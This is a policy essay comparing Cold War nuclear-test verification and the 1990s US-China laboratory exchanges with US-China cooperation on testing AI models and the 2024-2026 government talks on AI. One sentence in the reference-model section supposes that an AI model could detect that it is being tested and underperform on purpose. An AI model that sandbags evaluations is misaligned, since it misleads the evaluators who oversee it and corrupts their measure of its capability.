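### How a cautious correction became an accusation

Soon after the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained in private, and the Soviet government strongly rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously accepted that the yield estimates needed a correction for the difference in rock. The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount from the Soviet magnitude and then use the Nevada formula as before. But the panel chose an amount about half as large as the seismic data suggested.

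The difference can decide whether a test looks legal. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) puts the official correction at 0.2 magnitude units, when the evidence at the time pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk. The paper's formula for large Nevada tests is log Y = 1.25m − 4.95, where Y is the yield and m is the magnitude. The table applies this formula to a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1, once for each of several corrections.

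| Amount subtracted | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| None | 473 |
| 0.20 (the official correction in 1977) | 266 |
| 0.35 | 173 |
| 0.40 | 150 |
| 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh's best estimate) | 130 |

The panel chose a small correction, which keeps the estimates high, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet explosion. That is a sensible way to produce a worst case, but the Reagan administration treated the worst case as evidence of what had happened. From 1981, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

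Officials also misused the margin of error. The official uncertainty in American seismic estimates was a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of producing a reading that low, and an equal chance of producing one above 600, so nobody could have relied on the error to hide a violation. In 1988 the director of the arms control agency told a House committee that the government couldn't verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, which was "why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating the treaty".

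The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the whole record and found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 seemed to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests seemed to exceed it when analysts used the same method. If a country often tests close to the limit, some readings of its tests will come out above it.

### What seismologists knew without official help

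The science of this dispute is a strong example for sceptics of official exchanges. Evernden and a colleague had demonstrated the difference between the sites in the early 1970s. They did the work inside the Defense Department, which cleared it for publication and then, according to Evernden and Marsh, refused to accept its conclusions.

Seismologists could measure the difference from outside the Soviet Union in several ways. Large explosions also produce surface waves, which mostly avoid the hot rock deep under Nevada, so researchers could estimate a yield from the surface waves and compare it with the estimate from P waves. They could also use arrival times, because P waves that arrive late have usually passed through hotter rock and lost more energy. For decades Soviet seismologists had published arrival times from their standard stations, including one at Semipalatinsk, and these data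 could help clear the Soviet Union. Evernden used them to estimate the correction at 0.45.

The Office of Technology Assessment also printed estimates by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. The estimates ranged from 140 to 161 kilotons and averaged 150. In February 1987 an official from the Livermore weapons laboratory told a Senate committee that statistical studies of Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit, so some of the government's own weapons scientists agreed with its critics on this point.

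Private scientists had gained access to the Soviet Union by then. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and the two installed three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakhstan test site. The agreement also provided for chemical explosions of known size, to check how well the local rock carried seismic waves. One station detected a 10-ton explosion from 255 kilometres away. Khalturin and colleagues list three joint American and Soviet explosions from September 1987, the largest using 20 tons.

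In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey take over this work and install 12 stations. The White House rejected the idea, even as it criticised seismologists for having no data from inside the Soviet Union. A year later the administration said that comparing such stations with its preferred method would serve "no practical purpose", and complained in the same set of answers that seismologists didn't have enough data.

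Still, published research had not settled how large the biggest Soviet tests were. Evernden and Marsh calculated that the largest tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons, even after their generous correction. They thought some remaining detail of the seismology probably explained this, and they saw no military advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. But a suspicious official could disagree, and Sykes and colleagues, who also rejected the charge of cheating, produced estimates about 25 kilotons lower.

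Seismologists could reduce random errors by combining estimates from different types of seismic wave. For example, three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of 2, have a combined uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5. But combining estimates doesn't remove an error that affects all of them, such as a wrong correction for the rock. To correct that error, they needed a nuclear explosion of known yield at the Soviet site. A 20-ton chemical explosion was a poor substitute because it released less than a seven-thousandth of the energy of a 150-kiloton test. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that calibrating the site with a nuclear explosion would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 to 1.3. For a reading of 150 kilotons, that would narrow the likely range from about 100–225 kilotons to 115–195.

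### Two explosions in 1988

The treaty's protocol already contained a partial solution. It required each government to give the other the yields of two tests for every geologically distinct testing area, but only after both had ratified the treaty. American senators held up ratification partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough, and this delayed the exchange of data that would improve the measurements. The two sides finally exchanged the data in June 1988.

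As the Office of Technology Assessment noted, the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported, and many experts doubted that unchecked numbers would be of much use. If American officials thought the Soviets were cheating on the tests, they could also think the Soviets would lie about the yields.

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests at the test site, with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface record how quickly the cable gets shorter. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so the engineers can estimate the yield from the wave's speed. However, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The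 method also requires the host to announce the test and let foreigners set up their equipment beside the bomb.

Specialists from the American and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, according to Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, part of an archive about cooperation between the laboratories. The governments agreed to settle the argument over methods through the Joint Verification Experiment, which consisted of two explosions, one at each country's test site. Each explosion had to be between 100 and 150 kilotons, and each side could bring its own instruments to the other's test. The Americans exploded their bomb, code-named Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviets exploded theirs at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

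The official results were secret, but some of them reached the newspapers. Priestley, Walter and colleagues also measured the Soviet test, using a wave that travels through the Earth's crust and four seismic stations up to about 750 kilometres away (*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, 1990).

| Measurement | Nevada test (kilotons) | Semipalatinsk test (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
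| American, at the site | 155–163 | 115 |
| Soviet, at the site | Not made public | 122 |
| Seismic, from a distance | 140 (Soviet) | 118 (Priestley and colleagues) |

The results for the Soviet test agree closely. The two governments' on-site figures differ by about 6%, and the seismic estimate lies between them.

The Nevada results were more embarrassing for the Americans. Their preferred method had put an American test above the treaty's limit, while the distant seismographs they had dismissed as unreliable put it at 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. TASS reported that the American equipment had registered an American "violation". The US State Department said the test had complied with the treaty, and the chief American negotiator said neither side had a problem with it.

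They were probably right, since a reading of 160 is well within the method's stated error for a legal test. But American officials were now using the reasoning that seismologists had urged them for ten years to apply to Soviet tests. The two governments agreed on how to interpret this evidence only after an awkward reading on American soil.

### Data and acceptance

The contact gave the American government some valuable data. Its own staff measured the yield of a Soviet nuclear test, and the Soviets handed over the yields of five earlier tests. Both governments could have published most of this. In 1989 Soviet scientists did publish the yields of many past explosions at Semipalatinsk, and seismologists could check them without a visit. Ringdal (1989) compared them with seismic records from Norway. Sykes found that the yields of the three largest fell very close to a line drawn from explosions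 elsewhere in the world and based on none of the Soviet figures.

The official exchange was less useful to outside scientists than the Soviet article. The US government refused to release the yields of the joint test and the five earlier tests, even though, according to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviet Union had given permission. Campaigners sued for the data, but a court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union broke up.

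Published research probably could not have replaced the American cable in the Soviet test site. Private stations and published papers had not persuaded the American government to drop its charge of Soviet violations, but officials who distrusted both Soviet announcements and academic seismologists could not easily dismiss readings from their own instrument. After the experiment, the two sides agreed on how to verify the treaty. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

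Lab-to-Lab credits the experiment with making ratification possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought its main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". Participants in a historic experiment tend to think well of it, but the scientists did continue working together.

Van der Vink and Paine are much less impressed, arguing that the administration opposed further limits on testing and used the dispute over measurement to delay them. CORRTEX can't detect a secret test, so it couldn't help police a complete ban, and arguing about it took time away from the question of a ban. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials regarded the method's limitations "as virtues" for this reason. If so, the experiment partly removed an obstacle that American officials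 had created.

Neither author was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for the group that set up the private stations. But the seismic evidence supports their main complaint. The government could have adopted a better correction in 1977 without meeting any Soviet scientists.

The end of the Cold War also makes it hard to say how much credit the experiment deserves. Mikhail Gorbachev had improved relations before the explosions, and by September 1990 the Senate had many reasons to trust Moscow more than it had in 1983. Official contact probably added little to the science but helped the treaty a fair amount, mostly by giving officials a respectable reason to change their minds.

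### Many countries, one set of records

A larger group of countries had been working on a less contentious part of the problem since 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to plan a worldwide exchange of seismic data. In the group's first big trial, in 1984, national stations sent in simple readings, such as when a wave arrived and how large it was, and centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington used them to compile lists of seismic events. In a second trial, in 1991, stations also sent the recorded waves, so an analyst could check another country's reading against the original. A third trial began in 1995 and became the starting point for the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

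The experts could have written the formats and procedures without trials, but they needed trials to find out whether dozens of countries would send usable data on time and whether separate centres would produce the same list of seismic events from it. The trials were closer to the allied governments' joint AI tests than to the explosions of 1988.

The group's centres also worked out where and when an event had happened, but left each government to decide whether it was a nuclear explosion. That helped American and Soviet experts to work together in 1984, when relations between their governments were very poor. American and Chinese AI evaluators could divide the work the same way, by agreeing on how to record a test and leaving each government to decide whether the result is alarming. This would postpone the harder half of calibration, but it might let them start.

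### A shared reference model

The closest AI equivalent of the joint explosions would be a reference model, which both governments test so that they can compare their scales. Suppose American evaluators give two open-weight models scores of 40 and 60 on a private hacking test, and Chinese evaluators give the same models 25 and 35 on a different private test. Ten points on the Chinese test then correspond to twenty on the American one. If the Americans start to worry at 70, the equivalent Chinese score is 40. If Chinese officials don't worry until 45, which would be 80 on the American scale, the two governments really do disagree about what is dangerous, by ten points on the American scale.

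They need at least two models, because results from one model can't show whether the tests differ by a fixed amount or whether one test's scale is more stretched than the other's. In the seismic formula, the first is a difference in a and the second is a difference in b.

Neither government would have to show the other any test questions, just as the United States kept its values of a and b secret throughout the dispute. The comparison still carries some risk, because a score on a well-known model reveals roughly how hard the test is. American officials may think even that reveals too much about the classified cyber benchmark.

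The two governments would get more from meeting than from just posting their scores if they used the meeting to compare thresholds that neither will publish, and to ask each other how they chose them.

A calibration for AI models may not stay useful for as long as one for nuclear tests, because the models change within months. The rock under Semipalatinsk doesn't change, so one good calibration improved the estimates for past tests as well as future ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four weeks after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, and a conversion that worked for the old model could fail for the new one, perhaps because the new model has memorised more of the code in one of the tests. Evaluators would have to keep repeating the comparison, although running a model twice costs far less than a nuclear test.

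A more serious problem is that dangerous capability has no agreed unit. A kiloton is an amount of energy, and a bomb has the same yield whether scientists measure it with a cable or with a seismograph in Norway. Radiochemical methods can measure yield to within about 10%, so seismologists had something to check their formulas against. AI evaluators have no such standard for hacking ability or help with biological weapons. If an American test and a Chinese test agree, they may both be wrong in the same way, especially if a model can detect that it is being tested and underperforms on purpose. The hours a human expert would need for a task are a bit more like a unit than a percentage score is, but they depend on the expert. On open-ended tasks, judge models and human graders don't even reliably agree.

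The American and Soviet governments had also both signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so better measurements could help settle who was obeying it. The United States and China have no agreed limit for AI capabilities, and a reference model wouldn't create one.

In 1977, the American panel deliberately chose a cautious correction, and other officials later treated the resulting numbers as evidence of cheating. An AI evaluator who fears missing a danger may likewise report the highest score anyone could get from a rival's model, and the rival's government may take it as an accusation. The two sides could easily avoid some of this trouble by telling each other which numbers are best guesses and which are worst cases.

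## Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in the 1990s

In October 1994 Siegfried Hecker, the director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited the scientists who designed China's bombs. His hosts in Mianyang, Sichuan, talked freely, even about the Tiananmen Square protests, but didn't tell him that their academy was testing a nuclear weapon in Xinjiang that week. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) still credits the visit with giving Americans their best view yet of China's weapons establishment.

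The laboratory programme that followed is a good test of the claim that working relationships make governments cooperate sooner and misread each other less. The scientists got on well, but the programme collapsed within five years.

### What relationships are supposed to do

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described epistemic communities, networks of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. Governments facing a difficult technical problem turn to such experts, and if the experts in several countries agree, their governments' policies tend to converge. Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear weapons. He argued that American strategists and scientists worked out a theory of arms control around 1960, won over officials in Washington, and spread it to Soviet counterparts before the two governments agreed to limit missile defences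 in 1972.

Anne-Marie Slaughter made a related argument in her 2004 book *A New World Order*. She wrote that regulators and judges increasingly deal directly with their foreign counterparts, sharing information, helping each other enforce rules and gradually adopting similar ones. They also want a good reputation among their counterparts, which gives them a reason to keep their word.

If these theories apply here, Chinese scientists should have picked up American ideas about nuclear security and persuaded Beijing to act on them. People who had worked together should also have found it easier to resume work after a dispute. Evidence that Chinese policy changed before the contacts, or changed as much without them, would count against the theories, as would evidence that the experts agreed but their governments ignored them. Defenders of the theories can always blame a failure on politics, so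 the timing of particular policy changes is better evidence than whether the programme survived.

### How the exchanges began

The relationships between the scientists predated the exchange programme. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with ties to China's weapons scientists, met the American physicist Ray Nix in Copenhagen in 1964. Nix later went to work at Los Alamos, which Yang visited in 1978. Yang then spent years arranging visits between the two countries' weapons scientists. In the early 1980s he got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Five more Americans went in 1990, and the Chinese knew that three of them had links to American intelligence.

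Agnew took home some rock for Los Alamos to analyse. As with Soviet tests, knowing the rock helps analysts work out the size of an explosion. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels later allowed the United States to estimate Chinese yields more precisely. China could have published this information but evidently didn't want to, so the Americans needed China's permission to visit in order to learn it.

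The Chinese also asked Agnew for help with permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons. RAND thinks these were harder to share with China because experts had so little contact. In this case the experts were in contact and Agnew took the request to Washington himself, but Energy Department officials refused it, saying that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow such help.

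After the Soviet Union broke up, Hecker worried that China might also be guarding its nuclear material badly, and he lobbied the Energy Department for a programme. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to set one up. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) dates the programme from that request. Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia, another weapons laboratory. Hecker objects that it "wasn't quite that simple", because the laboratories had been building contacts for more than a decade. Both accounts seem fair, since the scientists made the programme possible but couldn't start it without official approval.

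As conditions of approval, the State Department confined the work to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and a committee from six parts of the government oversaw it. Hecker complains that Los Alamos lost its close ties with China's weapons scientists in the process. In that respect, the official programme was worse than the informal visits had been.

### A secure room near Beijing

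Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore took part for the United States. Their main partners were the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body. The two sides held workshops from 1996 and began joint projects in 1997. The largest project dealt with protecting nuclear material from theft and tracking how much of it a facility holds.

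Physical protection means fences, alarms and guards. Accounting is more like checking a shop's stock. A facility calculates its material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − known losses − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 15 and records 1 lost as waste. It should have 104 left. If the staff measure 103.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. That could be theft or measurement error, and staff with poor instruments can't tell which.

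Busch (2002), in *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting*, found that China's 1990 rules used the same formula as the International Atomic Energy Agency's published guidance. China's rules on physical protection also followed international guidance fairly closely. The material most attractive to a thief had to be kept behind two barriers, with armed guards all day and two locks so that nobody could enter alone. But in practice, Busch reports, China relied mainly on "guards, guns, and gates", and many of its plants were probably not built for precise accounting.

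China therefore had the guidance but apparently wasn't following much of it. Busch blames a shortage of money, poor coordination between departments, and officials who thought the existing system was good enough. None of these is a lack of tacit knowledge. A visiting expert might change an official's mind about whether better security is worth the cost, but that is persuasion, and a different benefit from teaching a skill. (Busch's evidence about Chinese practice is thin. It comes partly from American officials he doesn't name, and he admits that little information was available.)

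In the summer of 1998 the laboratories demonstrated a model system in a vault-like room at the civilian institute outside Beijing. The Americans supplied motion detectors, hand-shape readers, radiation detectors for doorways, a bar-code inventory and seals that show tampering. The Chinese supplied the building, the fence, the nuclear material and the equipment for measuring it. Sandia had already taught a two-week course on designing physical protection, and scientists from both countries had worked together on the specifications and drafted a glossary of terms. The demonstration was meant to show Chinese officials and nuclear managers that the equipment could work as one system.

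The programme's best example of an epistemic community comes from a workshop on export controls in August 1997. Eighteen scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to Beijing to hear how American weapons scientists help their government decide which nuclear goods to control. Prindle reports that a representative of the Chinese academy wanted the same role, and said "the government has to listen to us". This is close to what Haas would predict. China issued new export rules that same week, so the workshop can't have caused them, but it may have helped the academy's scientists claim a part in enforcing them.

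The joint projects also came too late to explain why China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996. Chinese scientists had already told Hecker in 1994 that their government would sign after a few more tests.

Other proposals failed. In 1996 the Americans suggested jointly studying seismic signals from mining, which would have helped both countries distinguish them from those of nuclear tests. The weapons academy said this wasn't its job, and the institute that had run China's nuclear tests feared that the data would reveal the yields of past explosions. Friendly contacts between the American and Chinese laboratories did not remove this secrecy, which seismologists had also met over Soviet tests before the joint explosions of 1988.

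### The espionage scandal

In 1995 a Chinese agent gave the CIA a document containing details of the W-88, an American submarine missile warhead. Suspicion fell on the weapons laboratories. The House created a committee under Christopher Cox in June 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. The committee began with satellite exports, later widened its inquiry to nuclear espionage, and finished its classified report around the start of 1999.

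The affair became a public scandal in March 1999, when *The New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the laboratory. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

The Cox committee's criticism of the exchanges was milder than the headlines. In passages quoted in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999), the committee warned that visits let Chinese scientists meet American weapons scientists outside official meetings, making it easier for China to target the Americans. It also complained that the government had never properly weighed the risks against the benefits. Di Capua, who worked at Livermore, says this amounted to calling the exchanges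 a "pipeline" for secrets, but the passages don't go that far.

A US intelligence assessment from April 1999, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had "probably accelerated" its nuclear weapons programme. But this doesn't show that the exchanges were to blame. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, wrote that the Cox committee presented no evidence that any classified information had been lost through laboratory visits, and cited an Energy Department advisory board in support. Busch says the exchange programme was "cleared of any involvement", but his only source is an unnamed laboratory official.

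A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the damage on behalf of the intelligence agencies, recommended a separate study of laboratory contacts that would consider their value as well as their risks. Hecker summarises this as advice not to throw the contacts out, but such a study might have concluded either for or against keeping them.

The exchanges ended before their value was clear. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories. According to the Livermore abstract *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), the programme's payoff "was just beginning", so even its defenders had limited results to point to.

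Diplomacy recovered faster than the laboratory exchanges. Medeiros (2001) describes how American and Chinese policymakers met in Beijing to plan for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2000 that conference produced its first consensus document of that kind since 1985. The laboratory programme had ended by the time the policymakers met, so their cooperation evidently did not require good relations between weapons scientists.

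### A letter with two conditions

In January 2004 Hecker met Hu Side, who had led the Chinese weapons academy and hosted him in Mianyang ten years earlier. Hu and Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear security agency, both wanted to restart the exchanges. General Qian Shaojun, who had toured the American laboratories in 1994, insisted on a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and "mutually beneficial". Brooks could get his colleagues to agree that it had been legal but, after the Cox Report, not that it had been beneficial.

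Hu explained to Hecker why the general wouldn't give way. Chinese newspapers had repeated the American accusations, and even friends and relatives of China's weapons pioneers had come to believe that the pioneers owed their success to spying. The relationship between Hu and Hecker helped the American side understand a demand that might otherwise have looked like obstruction. But the letter never came, and the weapons laboratories still hadn't resumed their exchanges in 2014, when Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* reported a Chinese-born expert's appeal to restart them.

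Civilian cooperation resumed, and in 2005 the two countries held another demonstration at the same institute near Beijing. It cost $6 million, according to TerraDaily's *US Works With China On Nuke Security* (2005). Brooks told reporters that, to the best of his knowledge, it was the first of its kind in China, although the Americans had held one there seven years earlier. He may have meant something narrower, but his remark suggests poor institutional memory.

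The later work went beyond demonstrations to include training on theft by insiders and efforts to strengthen Chinese regulations and inspections (Pacific Forum, 2019). Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at sites holding radioactive sources near the venues. In 2011 they agreed to build a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, which opened in 2016. According to Pregenzer (2011, *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*), the centre's designers based its testing facilities largely on Sandia's. Carnegie (2012) reported that an American participant at a 2012 meeting said the Chinese had developed a strong stake in the centre.

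The methods of the 1990s came back on a larger scale at the same civilian institute, but the direct link to the weapons academy mostly did not. This is a serious gap, because Busch thought China's military sites held most of its weapons-usable material. Hecker believes cooperation improved security at all of China's nuclear sites, but elsewhere in the same account he says he isn't sure how much the weapons complex adopted.

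### More money and access in Russia

The American programme with Russia's weapons laboratories began in 1992 and got much further than the Chinese one. Russian institutes were short of money after the Soviet collapse, and the United States paid for much of the work, while in the Chinese programme each side paid its own costs. Russia long kept Americans out of its most sensitive sites, but in 2001 it agreed to open most of those still closed. Sandia and a Russian institute also tested ways to monitor nuclear warheads in storage and in transit, which the Chinese programme never came close to doing.

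Years of contact may have made the Russians more willing to open their sites. But they also needed the money, and their security problems were more urgent, so we can't tell how much the friendships mattered. The friendships also didn't keep the warhead monitoring project going. The agreement that covered it expired in 2005, and Pregenzer reports that the project ended in 2008, just short of its full trial.

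Hecker found evidence that China's weapons scientists also cooperated with Russia's from the early 1990s until at least 2020, when the Chinese academy sent Russia's weapons laboratories medical supplies and a letter about their long friendship. Most of the work he could trace was on science useful for weapons, and little was on nuclear security. Scientists who trust each other can work together on whatever their governments want, including work that makes everyone else less safe.

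### What contact changed

The table gives a rough judgment of which results needed personal contact.

| Result | Did it need contact? | Could publication have replaced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better American estimates of Chinese test yields | Yes, access to the test site | Only if China had released the data |
| Chinese rules on nuclear material | Probably not much | Largely, since international guidance was public |
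| The model storage room | It helped | Perhaps, with manuals and the right equipment |
| The later training centre | Yes, for the joint design and funding | Only in part |
| Understanding General Qian's conditions | Yes, Hecker's friendship with Hu | No |

The second row is less clear than it looks. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, and American laboratories began training Chinese specialists that year, before China wrote its rules. Hecker says that five of these specialists laid the foundation of China's system for tracking nuclear material. It is unknown whether they could have done this with the agency's documents alone.

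Most of the testimony about the programme's benefits comes from participants. Hecker helped to create it, Prindle was managing part of it when she wrote her account, and Panofsky had spent years on scientific exchanges with China. Chinese views mostly reach us through Americans. These witnesses are most convincing when they report something awkward, such as the secret test or the letter that Brooks couldn't send. Their claims of influence need more care. Hecker says it took several visits to convince his Chinese colleagues that nuclear terrorism threatened them. But he also reports that Hu raised possible terrorism at the Olympics when they met in January 2004, so at least one of them needed little convincing. Even Busch, who wasn't a participant, writes both that the programme led to "significant progress" in security and that it stopped before it could make significant improvements.

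Hecker also thinks China was less interested in stealing American designs than in learning how American laboratories trained scientists and checked computer codes against experiments. He offers this as a correction to accounts of large-scale theft. Sceptics could use it too, because it suggests that open contact, including university study, helped China to build a better weapons establishment without anyone giving away a secret. The formal programme dealt only with safer subjects, but the benefits of contact have to be weighed against that possibility.

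Relationships also depend on who is in office. The programme's strongest supporter in the Energy Department, Charles Curtis, left in 1997. The following year China reorganised its nuclear bureaucracy and cut the staff of its atomic energy authority from 500 to 50. Prindle says the exchanges continued steadily through this, but adds that Chinese scientists' dealings with their government depended more on individuals than on institutions.

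Unofficial contact survived better than official contact. The Stanford political scientist John Lewis kept his links with China's weapons scientists throughout the scandal, and Hecker later joined him at Stanford and ran workshops with the Chinese scientists for years. They compared notes on North Korea's bomb programme after Hecker's visits there. Hecker thinks this improved both governments' assessments, though he admits that his own assessments had little effect on American policy. Officials would have had more power to act on such discussions, but the scandal had made them afraid to meet.

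American and Chinese AI evaluators could prepare for a similar political change by recording what each side learned and disclosed at each meeting and having both governments sign the record. A future official in Brooks's position could then show it to colleagues who doubted that the exchange had ever been beneficial.

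## US and Chinese government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first meeting specifically on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and it went badly. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. China sent foreign policy officials, who mainly wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to Singer. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the discussion drifting into politics and trade.

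The two governments have since set up an AI dialogue and agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. But as of 5 December 2026, neither appears to have announced any exchange of testing methods with the other.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both said that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. It's hard to know how much the Geneva meeting contributed to this. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its policy depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep humans in control, and they negotiated only when and where to announce it. The statement reveals little about how either country's command system works, but it committed Xi personally to a position, which no Chinese professor at an unofficial meeting could have done.

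The talks restarted in 2026 largely because of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. On 7 April Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that the company wouldn't release the model to the public. It let selected organisations use Mythos to protect their own systems. By July, 150 organisations in 15 countries had access. None of the organisations was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive had turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access.

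American officials had modest aims for the May summit in Beijing. One told reporters they wanted to "see if we should establish a channel of communication on AI matters", according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). After Donald Trump met Xi on 14 May, Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed five days later that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. A research centre at Fudan University wrote that the meeting mattered because it kept the two sides talking and moved them towards shared bottom lines, not because it produced a breakthrough.

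The dialogue took four months to begin. In early September, two people familiar with the plans said Bessent would lead talks in the middle of the month, but a White House official denied that any such meeting was planned. According to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), the Americans wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information.

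On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. They kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and China didn't immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

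China accepted within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue and an incident channel. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

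*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical official statements from the two governments. The Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese call them the "AI Dialogue". In both statements, the purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither quoted passage mentions testing.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. No Chinese official seems to have made a similar statement in public. Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers this agreement but doesn't mention testing methods, and neither does Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling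 for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

The accounts of Shenzhen also differ on what the leaders did agree. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but he also described the agreement as covering any "major military operation". A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first version but not the second. Xinhua quotes neither statement and reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control, but doesn't present this as something Trump agreed to. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but that phrase appears in neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one.

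In September the two sides promised another round of the dialogue by November. There is no public sign that it happened, unless the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counts. Officials may have met privately, and testers may even have exchanged documents. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but the unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about tariffs.

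### Who can test and who can commit

An exchange of testing methods needs people who understand the tests and people who can authorise them to talk. In both countries these are different people, as the table shows.

| Person or body | Tests models? | Can commit the government? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yes | No |
| American security agencies | Yes, partly in secret | Not alone |
| Treasury Secretary Bessent | No | Yes, with Trump's support |
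| CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes | No |
| CnAISDA | No, though some members do | No, but it represents China's AI safety institutions abroad |
| Vice-Premier He Lifeng | No | Yes, with Xi's support |

The Treasury leads the talks, but CAISI, which has the testing practices, belongs to the Commerce Department. The Treasury official who expects to exchange those practices would therefore need the cooperation of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The two have differed over chip restrictions, though the Treasury official played this down after Shenzhen.

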